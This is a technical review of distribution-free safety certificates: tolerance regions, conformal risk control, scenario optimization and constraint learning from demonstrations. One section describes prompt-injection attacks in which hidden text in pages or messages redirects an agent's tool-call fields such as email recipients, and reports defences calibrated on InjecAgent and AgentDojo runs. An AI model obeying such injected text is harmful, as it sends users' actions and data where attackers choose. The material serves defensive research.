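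The same approach works for any groups defined in advance. If the insurer worries that its set rejects too many safe trips on icy roads, it can calibrate a separate threshold on icy trips alone. The marginal guarantee then requires at least 19 icy trips. Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 cases in a typical group.

### Why no method can cover every input

The insurer might go further and let the permitted speeds vary continuously with air temperature, so that at least 95% of safe trips pass at every temperature. No method can guarantee this in a useful way without assumptions about how safe speeds depend on temperature. Vovk proved a version of this in 2012, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

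Because temperature is continuous, the chance that a recorded trip took place at any exact temperature, say 3.2174 °C, is zero. A second world could be identical to the real one except that one safe trip in a million takes place at exactly 3.2174 °C and at any chosen speed, say 200 km/h. Every safe trip at this temperature would then have a speed of 200 km/h, so a method that works in every possible world must permit 200 km/h at this temperature for at least 95% of the samples it might receive.

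However, a sample of 198 trips from the second world has a 99.98% chance of containing none of these odd trips, in which case it looks just like a sample from the real world. The method must therefore permit 200 km/h at this temperature for at least 94.98% of samples from the real world too. Making the odd trips rarer brings this figure as close to 95% as we like. The speed and temperature were arbitrary, so the method must permit each speed at each temperature with probability at least 95%. The insurer could do equally well by ignoring its data and permitting everything 95% of the time and nothing the other 5%.

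This conclusion holds for every distribution in which the input is continuous, even smooth and simple ones, because the method's guarantee must also hold for awkward ones. Stronger assumptions or weaker guarantees avoid the problem. One option is to guarantee the failure rate within predefined groups, such as trips at temperatures above and below freezing. Another is to protect every group that makes up at least a tenth of trips, without naming the groups, by running the ordinary method with α = 0.5%. Even if all the failures fall in one such group, its failure rate is at most 0.5% / 0.1, or 5%. This requires at least 199 calibration trips, instead of the 19 needed for α = 5%, and makes the set larger for everyone.

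### Conformal risk control

In the methods above, each case is either covered or not. In 2024 a group that included Angelopoulos and Bates introduced conformal risk control, which extends the method to losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the share of a payment that is misdirected.

Let λ measure how permissive a rule is, and let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration case i. The method picks the largest λ for which

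(1 + L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 stands for the unknown loss on the next case, which is set to its worst possible value. No limit below 1/(n + 1) is therefore achievable, even if every calibration loss is 0. If every loss is 0 or 1 and n = 198, a limit of 5% allows at most 8 failures among the calibration cases, which again gives the 190th smallest score.

The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. To prove this, let λ* be the most permissive setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses, including the next one, is at most α. The method counts the next loss as the largest possible, so it never picks a setting more permissive than λ*. If losses can only grow as the rule becomes more permissive, the next loss at the chosen setting is no greater than at λ*. Since λ* doesn't depend on the order of the cases, exchangeability makes the expected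 loss at λ* the same for all n + 1 of them, and it is at most α because their average is.

The proof requires monotone losses, which never fall as λ rises. Some natural measures break this condition. For example, the share of an agent's actions that do harm can fall when the agent is allowed to continue, because harmless actions follow the harmful one. Like the basic marginal guarantee, the result holds only on average over calibration samples.

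### Tool calls with roles

Language models increasingly act by filling in structured requests, called tool calls. A call that sends an email has fields for the recipient, the body and any attachments. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the model reads. It may be fine for this text to influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a certificate for tool calls as a whole can miss this difference. They give each field a role, such as target (where an action goes), credential, command or content. They count a violation when outside text changes a field against the user's wishes and the safeguard lets the change through. If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall violation rate of α allows a rate of up to α/p for that role, because all the violations could occur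 in that role. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so an overall limit of 1% allows violations in up to about 8% of target fields.

Rahman and colleagues tested the idea by replaying recorded runs of six language models under attack. On the InjecAgent benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini and an overall limit of 10%, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but every attacked target field got through. The effect was smaller on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, chat and travel tasks. With GPT-4o and the same limit, violations affected 10.5% of target fields in one split of the data, and an average of 5.0% over 20 splits in a separate analysis.

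Their solution is to apply conformal risk control separately to each role. A detector compares each field with the outside text and with the user's request, and each role gets its own threshold. With a 1% limit for target fields, average violation rates ranged from 0% to 0.3% across the six models. The safeguard also blocked a lot of legitimate work:

| Safeguard, average over six models | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged fields are restored |
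|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

These completion rates come from recorded runs, so they don't show how an agent would have adapted after a refusal.

The 1/(n + 1) floor is also a problem for rare roles. Credential fields appeared between 0 and 22 times in a calibration set, far too few to certify a limit of 1%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands. They acknowledge that the certificate then covers the pool and not credentials alone, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. To certify credentials alone at 1% with 95% confidence, they would need about 300 credential fields, in line with the 299 clean trials in the table for fixed sets. They had 91 across all six models, enough for a limit of about 3%.

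The violation rate also depends on how common attacks are, because its denominator includes fields that nobody attacked. In AgentDojo, attackers went after 85% to 94% of target fields. If they went after only one in 1,000, a safeguard that stopped nothing would have a violation rate of at most 0.1% and meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues note that calibrating on attacked fields alone removes this dependence, just as calibrating on dangerous situations does for the driver-warning system. Calibrating on attacked fields seems the better default for a security certificate, since the attacker decides how often to attack.

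### Risk budgets for chains of actions

A limit on the risk per field can still allow a high risk per task. If an agent fills in 20 target fields in each task and 1% of such fields are violated, up to 20% of tasks could contain a violation. Some harms also arise only from a combination of actions. Reading a private certificate and sending an email may each be legitimate, but together they can leak the certificate.

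*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) takes the whole episode as the unit. It keeps a ledger of harmful events, such as private data leaving the system or a payment that an attacker requested. Before each action, a simple scorer rates the risk, and a gate stops the agent if the score exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if any event enters the ledger before the agent stops, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold never makes the agent stop earlier, and an event stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage. The loss is therefore monotone in the threshold, so conformal risk control applies.

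The experiment used 984 recorded AgentDojo episodes for each of two small language models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Each of 200 random splits used half the episodes for calibration and the other half for testing. Without a gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5 episodes and 22.5% of Qwen3 episodes contained harm.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues calibrated a gate on the share of executed actions that were harmful, adjusted to make it monotone. With a limit of 5%, the Qwen2.5 agent had a harmful-action rate of 2.7%, but 13.3% of its episodes contained harm, the same as with no gate. When they calibrated on the ledger instead, the share of harmful episodes stayed below the limit on average, although individual test batches could exceed it.

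At strict limits, the gate stopped most of the agents' work. The Qwen2.5 agent completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate. With a 5% limit, it completed about 7% when the scorer used the full episode history and 17% when the scorer used a randomly chosen part of it. With the same limit and the partial history, the gate stopped 99% of Qwen3 episodes.

The gate can't avoid blocking some harmless episodes when the scorer can't tell them from harmful ones. Suppose 20% of episodes end in a leak, and the other 80% look the same to the scorer up to the final action. To keep harm below 5%, the gate must block at least three quarters of the leaks, and it will then block the same share of the harmless final actions. Yu and colleagues try to give the scorer better evidence by tracing which earlier records feed into a proposed action. On 320 constructed episodes, 80 of them leaks, this let the gate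 stop every leak and no harmless episode, whereas giving the scorer the full history led the gate to stop a third of the harmless ones. On the AgentDojo recordings, however, tracing did no better than choosing the same number of earlier records at random.

The certificate covers only the harms that the ledger can detect. The ledger finds leaks by looking for exact copies of marked private text, so if an agent paraphrased a secret before sending it, the leak could be left out of the loss. Yu and colleagues haven't had the ledger independently checked for such errors.

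## Scenario optimization, from 2005

Scenario optimization uses one batch of trips to choose several numbers at once, such as the four sides of a box, and to certify the result. Conformal calibration chooses only the threshold, and the insurer needs other data to fix the shape of its set beforehand. Scenario optimization comes from control engineering, where a controller must work even though its designers have only rough values for quantities such as friction or the weight of a load. Campi, Carè and Garatti write in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* that many control scientists think of scenario optimization as a way to choose the sample size for a randomized design method.

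### Sampling the constraints

Let x be a decision, such as the sides of a box or the settings of a controller, and let z be an uncertain case, such as a trip or a possible load. Each case imposes a constraint, f(x, z) ≤ 0. The designer wants the cheapest decision whose violation probability is at most ε:

minimize cost(x) subject to P{f(x, z) > 0} ≤ ε.

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced such chance-constrained problems in the 1950s. They are usually very hard to solve exactly, even when the distribution of z is known, and in many applications it isn't. Robust optimization avoids probabilities by enforcing the constraint for every possible case, but a single very unlikely case can then determine the design. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gives an example in which x must be at least 1,000,000 in one case in a million and at least 0 in all the others. If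 the goal is to minimize x, the robust solution is x = 1,000,000, but a designer who tolerates a violation probability of just over one in a million can choose x = 0.

Their alternative is to draw N independent cases and enforce only the constraints that those cases impose:

minimize cost(x) subject to f(x, z₁) ≤ 0, …, f(x, z_N) ≤ 0.

This is the scenario program. Standard software solves it efficiently if it is convex. Roughly, this means that if two decisions satisfy a constraint, so does every decision on the straight line between them. The solution satisfies all the sampled constraints, so the remaining task is to bound how often it violates new ones.

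### Support constraints

Most sampled constraints have no effect on the solution. Those whose removal would change it are called support constraints. Calafiore and Campi prove that a convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many cases the designer samples.

The proof for two variables is by contradiction. Suppose there were three support constraints. Removing any one of them gives a solution with a lower objective value that still satisfies all the other constraints. On the line segments from the original solution to each of these three solutions, take the points where the objective has the same value, slightly below the original optimum. Because the objective is linear, the three points lie on one straight line, so one of them lies between the other two. This middle point could violate only the constraint whose removal produced it, but the two outer points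 satisfy that constraint, so by convexity the middle point does too. It therefore satisfies every constraint and has a lower objective value than the optimum, which is impossible.

This limit leads to a certificate. If we leave out each of N + 1 cases in turn and solve the program for the other N, the solution can violate the omitted constraint only if that constraint supports the solution for all N + 1 cases. This is true of at most d constraints, so the average violation probability is at most d/(N + 1). Like the conformal ranking argument, this relies on the fact that each of the N + 1 cases was equally likely to be the new one.

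Turning a bound on the average violation probability into one that holds with high confidence takes many cases. By Markov's inequality, the violation probability exceeds ε in at most a fraction d/(ε(N + 1)) of samples. With four variables, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, keeping this fraction at or below β would require 7,999 cases.

### The binomial-tail bound

Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008) derives the whole distribution of the violation probability, not only its average. It starts with fully supported programs, which always have exactly d support constraints.

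When m cases are drawn, one group of d cases supports the solution, and by symmetry each of the C(m, d) possible groups has probability 1/C(m, d) of being that group. A given group supports the solution when the decision based on its d cases alone also satisfies the other m − d constraints. If that decision has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^(m−d). Averaged over v, this probability must equal 1/C(m, d) for every m. The only distribution of v that meets this condition is P(v ≤ a) = a^d. With four variables (d = 4), a decision based on four cases therefore has an average violation probability of 80%.

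Given this distribution, they can add up the probability that a group supports the solution for N cases and has v above ε:

P(V > ε) = Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

If a convex program sometimes has fewer than d support constraints, the same sum is an upper bound. The designer therefore needs enough cases to bring the sum down to β. No bound that depends only on N, d and ε can be tighter, because the sum is exact for fully supported programs.

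An earlier bound by Calafiore and Campi considered the same groups but treated each as if its violation probability were only just above ε. It gives C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d), the same expression as sample compression, and can be extremely loose. Campi and Garatti illustrate this with 1,650 random points and the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three variables (its slope, height and width), and it contains at least 99% of the distribution with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. The older bound gives a lower limit of −47.4 on that confidence, which is meaningless. For the smallest disk around the points, 1 − 10⁻⁵ is only a lower limit on the confidence, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter can determine the disk alone.

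### The driving box as a program

The insurer's program has four variables: the lowest and highest permitted speeds and the gentlest and hardest permitted braking. It minimizes the width plus the height of the box while keeping every recorded safe trip inside. Minimizing the area would give the same box, but area isn't a convex function of the four sides. At most four trips support the solution, one on each side. If a trip lies in a corner, it touches two sides, so fewer than four trips support the solution and the certificate is conservative.

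With d = 4 and ε = 0.05, the sum is 1.01% for 197 trips and 0.98% for 198. The insurer therefore needs 198 trips, the same number as for Wald's tolerance rectangle and less than half of the 480 that the tightest-rectangle proof requires.

Finding N from the sum takes a short computer search. *On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs* (2009) derives an explicit sample size by applying a Chernoff bound, a standard estimate of small tail probabilities, to the sum. A widely used formula of this kind is

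N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For the box, this is 40 × (4.605 + 4), or 345 trips. The only benefit of the extra 147 trips is a formula that fits on one line.

| Scenario bound for the four-variable box | Safe trips needed |
|---|---|
| Bound on the average, with Markov's inequality | 7,999 |
| Earlier bound, equivalent to sample compression | 520 |
| Explicit formula | 345 |
| Binomial tail | 198 |

All four rows give only a coverage guarantee. Minimizing the size of the box tends to keep unsafe trips out, but the theorem would also hold for a program that minimized something else.

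### The same guarantee from conformal prediction

In the conformal version, the insurer scored 198 safe trips and used the 195th smallest score, the fourth largest, as its threshold. This also gives 95% coverage with 99% confidence. The two methods agree because split conformal prediction is itself a scenario program, as Lin and Bansal (2023) prove in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*.

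The program minimizes one variable, the threshold g, subject to every calibration score being at most g, except for k scores that the user discards. If the insurer discards the three largest scores, the solution is the fourth largest. An earlier theorem of Campi and Garatti on discarded constraints uses the binomial sum for i from 0 to k to bound the probability that such a threshold fails. With k = 3, this sum has the same four terms as the sum for a four-variable box with nothing discarded. Both methods also leave out an average of at most 4/199, or 2.0%, of new safe trips.

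The conformal insurer needs an earlier batch of data to train its model, but its set can then have any shape that a neural network can produce, and the number of parameters in the network does not affect the guarantee. The scenario insurer has no earlier batch and learns all four sides of its set from the 198 trips, but it has to express its problem as a convex program with few variables or find another way to count the trips that determine the set. Both insurers need independent cases for a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.

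### Counting the decisive cases afterwards

The bound depends on the number of variables, d, which can be large even when only a few cases determine the solution. For a program with 400 variables and 1,000 cases, the d/(N + 1) bound on the average violation probability is about 40%, even if only ten cases determine the solution. In *Wait and judge*, Campi and Garatti proposed solving the program first, counting its support constraints, and then bounding the violation probability. They showed that a program with k support constraints and more than k variables has nearly the same guarantee as a program with only k variables.

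Each support case would have violated the solution computed without it, so by the leave-one-out argument the share of such cases, k/N, estimates how often a new case will violate the solution. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, studied the joint distribution of the number of support cases and the violation probability. The violation probability was distributed very differently in two of their example problems, but in both, nearly all of the joint distribution lay in the same narrow band, so the count alone gave a good estimate of the violation probability.

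These results assumed that only one group of cases could reproduce the solution, which is a mild condition for convex programs but usually fails for non-convex ones. In a non-convex program, a constraint can matter without touching the solution. It may only rule out a better decision somewhere else, and several constraints may each be able to do this. Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, removed the assumption. They define complexity as the smallest number of sampled cases that would by themselves reproduce the same solution. For any k from 0 to N − 1, let t be the solution between 0 and 1 of

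(β/N) Σ C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), summed over m from k to N − 1,

and let ε(k) = 1 − t. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε(k), where k is the complexity that the designer observes.

The theorem applies to any rule that turns data into decisions and meets three conditions. The order of the cases must not matter. Adding cases that the current decision already satisfies must leave the decision unchanged, and adding one that it violates must change it. The variables can be anything, including discrete choices, and later work extends the idea to cases that an adversary alters and to cases drawn from agents who react to the decision. Without the assumption of a unique group, however, one can no longer bound the violation probability from below.

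Waiting gives the insurer a weaker guarantee. With 198 trips and β = 1%, the equation gives ε(4) = 7.3%, ε(3) = 6.4% and ε(2) = 5.5%. Even if only two trips determined the box, the bound would be higher than the 5% that the binomial tail guarantees in advance. The equation gives a higher bound because it has to allow for any complexity up to 198, whereas the older bound uses the fact that a box has at most four support trips. To report the smaller of the two bounds and keep β = 1% overall, the insurer would have to divide β between them.

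The method is more useful when there are many variables or when nobody knows how many cases might matter. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, designed a controller for the rudder and ailerons of an aircraft with seven uncertain physical parameters. They drew 2,000 sets of parameters and chose β = 10⁻⁷. In its convex form, the program has 18 variables, for which the binomial tail certifies a violation probability of about 2.4%. Only four of the 2,000 cases determined the solution, and the equation then gives 1.49%. (They report 1.53%, which matches a slightly looser formula for bounding the risk from both sides.)

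### The limit on conditional claims

The theorem's confidence applies to the whole procedure, averaged over all the samples that could have occurred, including those with other complexities. It therefore doesn't imply that, given an observed complexity of 1, the violation probability is very likely to be low. Garatti and Campi prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (2023) that, without further assumptions, no useful claim conditional on the observed complexity is possible.

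Their proof is a counterexample. The decision is a point in the plane, placed as low as possible without going below any sampled curve. Some curves are U-shaped and stacked vertically. The others are V-shaped, with their tips side by side on a horizontal line above the tips of the U-shaped curves. If the sample contains two or more V-shaped curves, the lowest permitted point is where an arm of one crosses an arm of another, so the complexity is 2. The complexity can be 1 only if the sample contains at most one V-shaped curve, and the chosen point then violates every V-shaped curve not in the sample.

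Suppose that 90% of all curves are V-shaped. Then the violation probability is at least 90% whenever the complexity is 1. This bound approaches 100% as V-shaped curves become more common. Any formula that gave a low violation probability for a complexity of 1 would be wrong here every time it applied. The original certificate still holds because samples with a complexity of 1 almost never occur. With 20 cases and 90% V-shaped curves, their probability is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸.

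A weak prior belief is enough to restore conditional claims. Suppose a designer with 20 cases believes that 90% of the curves are V-shaped, but allows a one-in-ten-million chance that none are. A complexity of 1 is certain if there are no V-shaped curves and almost impossible otherwise, so observing it shifts the odds to about 55 billion to one in favour of there being none. Garatti and Campi's formula then implies that the violation probability is at most 30% with probability at least 97.7%. A designer who was certain from the start that there were no V-shaped curves would get practically the same answer. But if the designer rules that out completely, the formula gives no assurance at any level up to 90%.

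The prior only needs to describe how likely each complexity is, not the full distribution of cases, and a designer may be able to base it on similar past problems. Assuming that the observed complexity wasn't astronomically unlikely seems reasonable in most applications, but a certificate that relies on this assumption is no longer distribution-free. A regulator who approves a design procedure for many companies can use the unconditional certificate without a prior, while an operator judging one finished design needs the prior.

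### Certifying properties that the design ignored

Users often want to know about a property of a finished design that wasn't among its constraints. After drawing its box, the insurer might ask how many safe drivers will come within 5 km/h of the top speed, since those drivers may complain about warnings. The insurer can't treat the trips inside the box as a fresh test, because they helped determine the top speed.

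In February 2026, Carè and colleagues published a method for answering such questions without new data. In the equation for ε(k), k becomes the number of cases in a smallest group that reproduces the design, plus the number of other sampled cases that fail the new property. If four trips determine the insurer's box and six others come within 5 km/h of its top speed, then k = 10. With 198 trips and β = 1%, at most 12.1% of new safe trips will leave the box or come that close to its top speed.

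The proof uses a counter, attached to the decision, that records how many sampled cases fail the new property. A new case that violates the original constraint changes the decision, and one that fails only the new property changes either the decision or the counter. The decision and counter together therefore meet the three conditions for a complexity certificate, even though the decision alone may not meet them for the new property.

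In the aircraft example, the original constraint guarantees stability and a cost of at most 12.04, where the cost combines deviations in the aircraft's motion with the effort of correcting them. Carè and colleagues asked how often the cost would exceed 80% of that value. Of the 2,000 sampled cases, 71 failed a stricter constraint that would guarantee the lower cost. Adding the four decisive cases gives k = 75, for which they certify that at most 6.94% of aircraft will exceed the lower figure. If they had instead tested the finished controller on 2,000 new cases and seen 71 failures, the binomial formula would have given a bound of about 6.2% at the same confidence. Reusing the data raises the bound by less than one percentage point and avoids the need for 2,000 more cases.

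The user has to choose the property without searching the sample for a favourable one. A user who checks many properties and reports only the best needs to multiply β by the number checked. At β = 10⁻⁷ this hardly matters, because after a thousand attempts there is still at least a 99.99% chance that every statement is true. At the insurer's β of 1%, even ten attempts would be too many, because they would raise β to 10%.

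### Neural reachable sets

Unlike the insurer, an engineer with a simulator can sample from inside an estimated safety set and find out which samples are unsafe, and can therefore certify something closer to soundness. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, tested sets of starting states from which a vehicle can avoid a collision. Calculating such a set exactly requires a grid over all states, which becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. A neural network called DeepReach approximates the set by giving each state a value. A positive value is supposed to mean that the vehicle can stay safe, but the network makes mistakes, so some states with positive values are unsafe.

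Lin and Bansal first draw 75,683 random states from the whole range, regardless of the values the network gives them, and simulate each one under the network's controller. If any simulation ends in a collision, they set a threshold at the highest value among the failed states and draw a new sample from the states above it. They stop when a full round produces no collisions, usually after three or four rounds. The explicit formula gives this sample size for one variable, with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The certificate bounds the unsafe share of the final set at 0.1%.

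They then checked each set with a million new samples. For a simple car model with a deliberately undertrained network, the violation rate was 3 in a million. The rate was 5 in a million for both a nine-dimensional problem in which three cars avoid each other and a six-dimensional rocket landing problem. A well-trained network for the simple car had a higher rate, 32 in a million. That network's original safe set was too small, so the procedure enlarged it instead of shrinking it.

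These rates are far below the certified 1,000 in a million, mostly because β is tiny and the formula is loose. They don't show that the designs are unusually safe, since 75,683 samples without a violation would suggest a violation rate of very roughly 1 in 75,683, or 13 in a million, for any system. The last round tests a set that was fixed before its samples were drawn, so the simple formula for fixed sets applies, and it would require only 36,823 samples. With β = 1%, a single run of 75,683 samples without a violation would certify a rate of at most 61 in a million. The extra samples do account for the repeated attempts, each of which gives a bad set another chance to pass.

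Requiring that no sampled run fails can make the set much smaller than necessary. In their 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal allowed some failures and adjusted the certificate using the binomial sum. For the three cars, lowering the certified safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the set from 0.56 to 0.81. They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes. For a rocket that had to avoid no-go zones, retraining increased the volume of the set from zero to 0.19 at a certified safe share of 99.99%.

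All of these figures are averages over the volume of the set. In the undertrained car model, the errors clustered near one heading, so a car that often started at that heading would face a higher risk than the certified figure. The certificate also depends on the simulator, because an unsafe state that looks safe in simulation counts as safe.

### Design data or a separate test set

Suppose the insurer has exactly 198 safe trips and no simulator. It can draw the box around all of them and certify a violation probability of at most 5%. Or it can draw the box around 108 trips and test it on the other 90, in which case it can certify the same 5% only if no test trip falls outside. If four different trips touch the sides of the box around all 198, this happens only when all four are among the 108 used for drawing, which has probability C(108, 4)/C(198, 4), or 8.6%. On average, about three of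 the 90 test trips would fall outside, and with three failures the insurer can certify only 10.7%. Holding out a test set wastes data here because the box is so simple that fitting it to the trips does little to weaken the guarantee.

For complicated designs, a test on fresh cases can be better than a complexity certificate. The test works with any design procedure, so the insurer could test a neural network with millions of parameters as easily as a box. A complexity certificate requires the three conditions on how data determine the decision, and the usual way of training a neural network may not satisfy them. Finding the complexity can also be slow, since the obvious method is to remove cases one by one and solve the program again each time. An upper limit on the complexity also gives a valid certificate, but a weaker one.

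A test set is also useful because engineers often try several versions of a program, look at the results, and adjust the constraints or the objective. The decision then depends on the data through their judgement as well as through the program, and the scenario theorems don't cover that dependence. A test set that nobody has looked at still gives a valid result. If new cases are easy to generate, as they are in simulation, it makes sense to use both the scenario theorems and a test set. Calafiore and Campi suggested this in 2005, because checking a finished decision involves no optimization and can therefore use a much larger sample than the design did.

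## Safety sets learned from demonstrations and labels, 2018 to 2026

Tolerance regions, conformal thresholds and scenario programs are calculated from records of safe trips but do not account for why the drivers chose those trips, even though the choices can be informative. If a courier in a hurry drives around a square instead of across it, crossing the square is probably unsafe or forbidden. Since 2018, roboticists have used this kind of inference to learn about unsafe behaviour from records that contain only safe behaviour.

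### Routes that demonstrators avoided

Chou and colleagues sample trajectories that satisfy the known constraints (the vehicle's dynamics, the limits on its controls, the start and the goal) but score better on the objective than the demonstrated one, for example by being shorter. They infer that each of these trajectories must break an unknown constraint.

If a 20-state trajectory scores better on the task objective than the demonstration, at least one of its states must be unsafe, but the comparison does not identify which. The learner can narrow this down by changing the demonstration one state at a time. If the altered trajectory scores better, the new state must be unsafe. An integer program then searches for maps of safe and unsafe cells that fit all the evidence.

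In a small test, a grid of 25 cells had about 34 million possible unsafe sets. The cells visited in four demonstrations narrowed these to 256, and the trajectories that scored better than the demonstrations on the task objective narrowed them to three. These three sets differed only in two cells. No further demonstration could separate them, because every better-scoring route through one of these cells also went through the other.

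If the vehicle moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, the learner can prove states unsafe only within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. A trajectory that goes deeper has to cross this outer shell first, and the unsafe states in the shell already explain why the demonstrator avoided that trajectory. The learner gains no information from a demonstration when no lower-cost trajectory exists, for example when the cost is path length and the demonstrator drives in a straight line.

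The inference assumes that the demonstrator is safe and close to optimal for a cost that the learner knows. If the demonstrator's cost may be up to 10% above the optimum, only trajectories that cost less than 1/1.1 of the demonstrated one are certain to be unsafe. If a driver went around the square to enjoy the view, the learner would wrongly infer that the square was unsafe. Chou and colleagues tested the method on human steering in a driving simulator. They treated trajectories below 90% of the human's cost as certainly unsafe, and gave those between 90% and 100% a probability of being unsafe that fell steadily to zero. The estimated map had the highest error of all their experiments.

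A state that the learner can't prove unsafe may still be unsafe, so a cautious planner would use only states that are safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* points out that this restriction often leaves no route to the goal. Its planner starts from a prior over possible constraints, discards those that conflict with the demonstrations, and looks for a plan that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε under the remaining belief. In a simulated maze, a quadcopter that planned this way and replanned as it sensed obstacles had an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for one that used only guaranteed-safe states. The ε here is a share of belief about what the constraint might be, rather than the share of new cases in which a violation occurs. If the prior gives too little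 weight to large obstacles, the stated probability of safety will be too high, and the demonstrations may not reveal this.

More informative demonstrations would reduce the uncertainty. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a method in which the learner chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the path is likely to touch the least certain part of the boundary. In simulations and on a robot arm, the method recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. It still assumes that demonstrators are locally optimal. Because the learner picks the tasks, the demonstrations are not independent draws from one distribution, so a certificate that requires such draws would need a separate sample.

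### The hull of demonstrated policies

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoCoRL, a method for inferring safety constraints without knowing what each demonstrator is trying to optimize. For example, an insurer could apply it to drivers on the same road who have different destinations and tastes, without knowing what those are. The method's basic unit is a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random.

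The setting is a constrained Markov decision process. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on both. Each step also incurs m kinds of cost, c₁ to c_m, between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, so no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ). A policy π is safe if its expected total cost of each kind stays within a budget b_j:

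J_j(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_j(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b_j for every j.

The learner is given k safe policies, but not their rewards, the costs, the budgets or the number of kinds of cost. It also needs a list of d features of states and actions, such as whether a car is too close to the one ahead, and every cost must be a weighted sum of these features. The feature expectations f(π) of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the d features. Cost j of the policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, J_j(π) = w_j · f(π), where w_j is the unknown list of weights for that cost.

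CoCoRL's safety set contains every policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature expectations. If π is in this set, then f(π) = Σ λ_i f(π_i), where the λ_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Therefore

J_j(π) = w_j · f(π) = Σ λ_i J_j(π_i) ≤ Σ λ_i b_j = b_j.

So every policy in the hull is safe. The same algebra shows that no policy in the hull does worse on any constraint than the worst demonstrator, so optimizing over the hull cannot produce an unsafe policy.

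Suppose driver A averages two seconds of speeding and six of tailgating per trip, while driver B averages six of speeding and two of tailgating. A policy that averages four seconds of each is in the hull, even if it drives nothing like A or B. It satisfies any limit on a weighted sum of the two that both drivers satisfy. But a policy that averages two seconds of each is outside the hull, although it looks safer than both drivers. The demonstrations don't establish that less speeding is better, since they are also consistent with a hidden rule that penalizes timid driving.

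This caution is unavoidable, because the hull is the largest set that the demonstrations can justify. The hull is a convex region with flat sides, so a list of linear limits describes it exactly. If those limits were the true constraints, every policy outside the hull would be unsafe. The learner would still have seen the same demonstrations, because every demonstrator obeys the limits and is optimal for some reward (a constant reward will do).

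As with the smallest rectangle around safe trips, the set is sound after only two demonstrators, and more demonstrators can only enlarge it. The rectangle's soundness depended on an assumption about the shape of the safe region, whereas in CoCoRL the safe region is convex because the constraints limit expected costs. With finitely many states and actions, the feature assumption is not restrictive either, since each state-action pair can be its own feature.

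With fewer features, the linearity assumption can fail. Suppose an obstacle is in the middle of a road, one demonstrator passes it on the left and another on the right, and the only feature is the car's average position across the road. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle has an average position between theirs, so it lies in the hull. Hitting the obstacle isn't a linear function of position. Adding a feature that records time spent inside the obstacle would exclude this policy, because that feature is zero for both demonstrators and so for every policy in the hull.

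The guarantee covers expected cost and generally implies little about a single trajectory. If the budget allows an average of 0.01 crashes per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in 100 counts as safe. Hard limits are a special case, because if every demonstrator's expected number of crashes is exactly zero, every policy in the hull also has an expected number of zero and therefore crashes with probability zero. However, no finite record can show that an expectation is exactly zero.

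Lindner and colleagues also explain why a more obvious approach, inverse reinforcement learning, fails to guarantee safety. This approach infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour and then maximizes it. Suppose there are two actions and the rules allow each at most half of the time. The only safe policy is to toss a fair coin. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal must value both actions equally, so always taking the first action is also optimal, even though it breaks the rules.

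### Checking the finite-sample theorem

In practice, the learner must estimate each demonstrator's feature expectations from recorded trajectories. Lindner and colleagues' theorem says how many it needs for every policy in the estimated hull to exceed its budgets by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − β. In this theorem ε is a margin of cost, so it isn't comparable to a violation probability. The number of trajectories per demonstrator is

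N > d ln(mk/β) / (2ε²(1 − γ)).

With 10 features, 3 constraints, 50 demonstrators, ε = 0.1, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the logarithm is ln 3,000, or 8.006, and the formula gives 40,032 trajectories per demonstrator, or about two million in total. A driver who makes four trips a day would need about 27 years to supply 40,032 trajectories.

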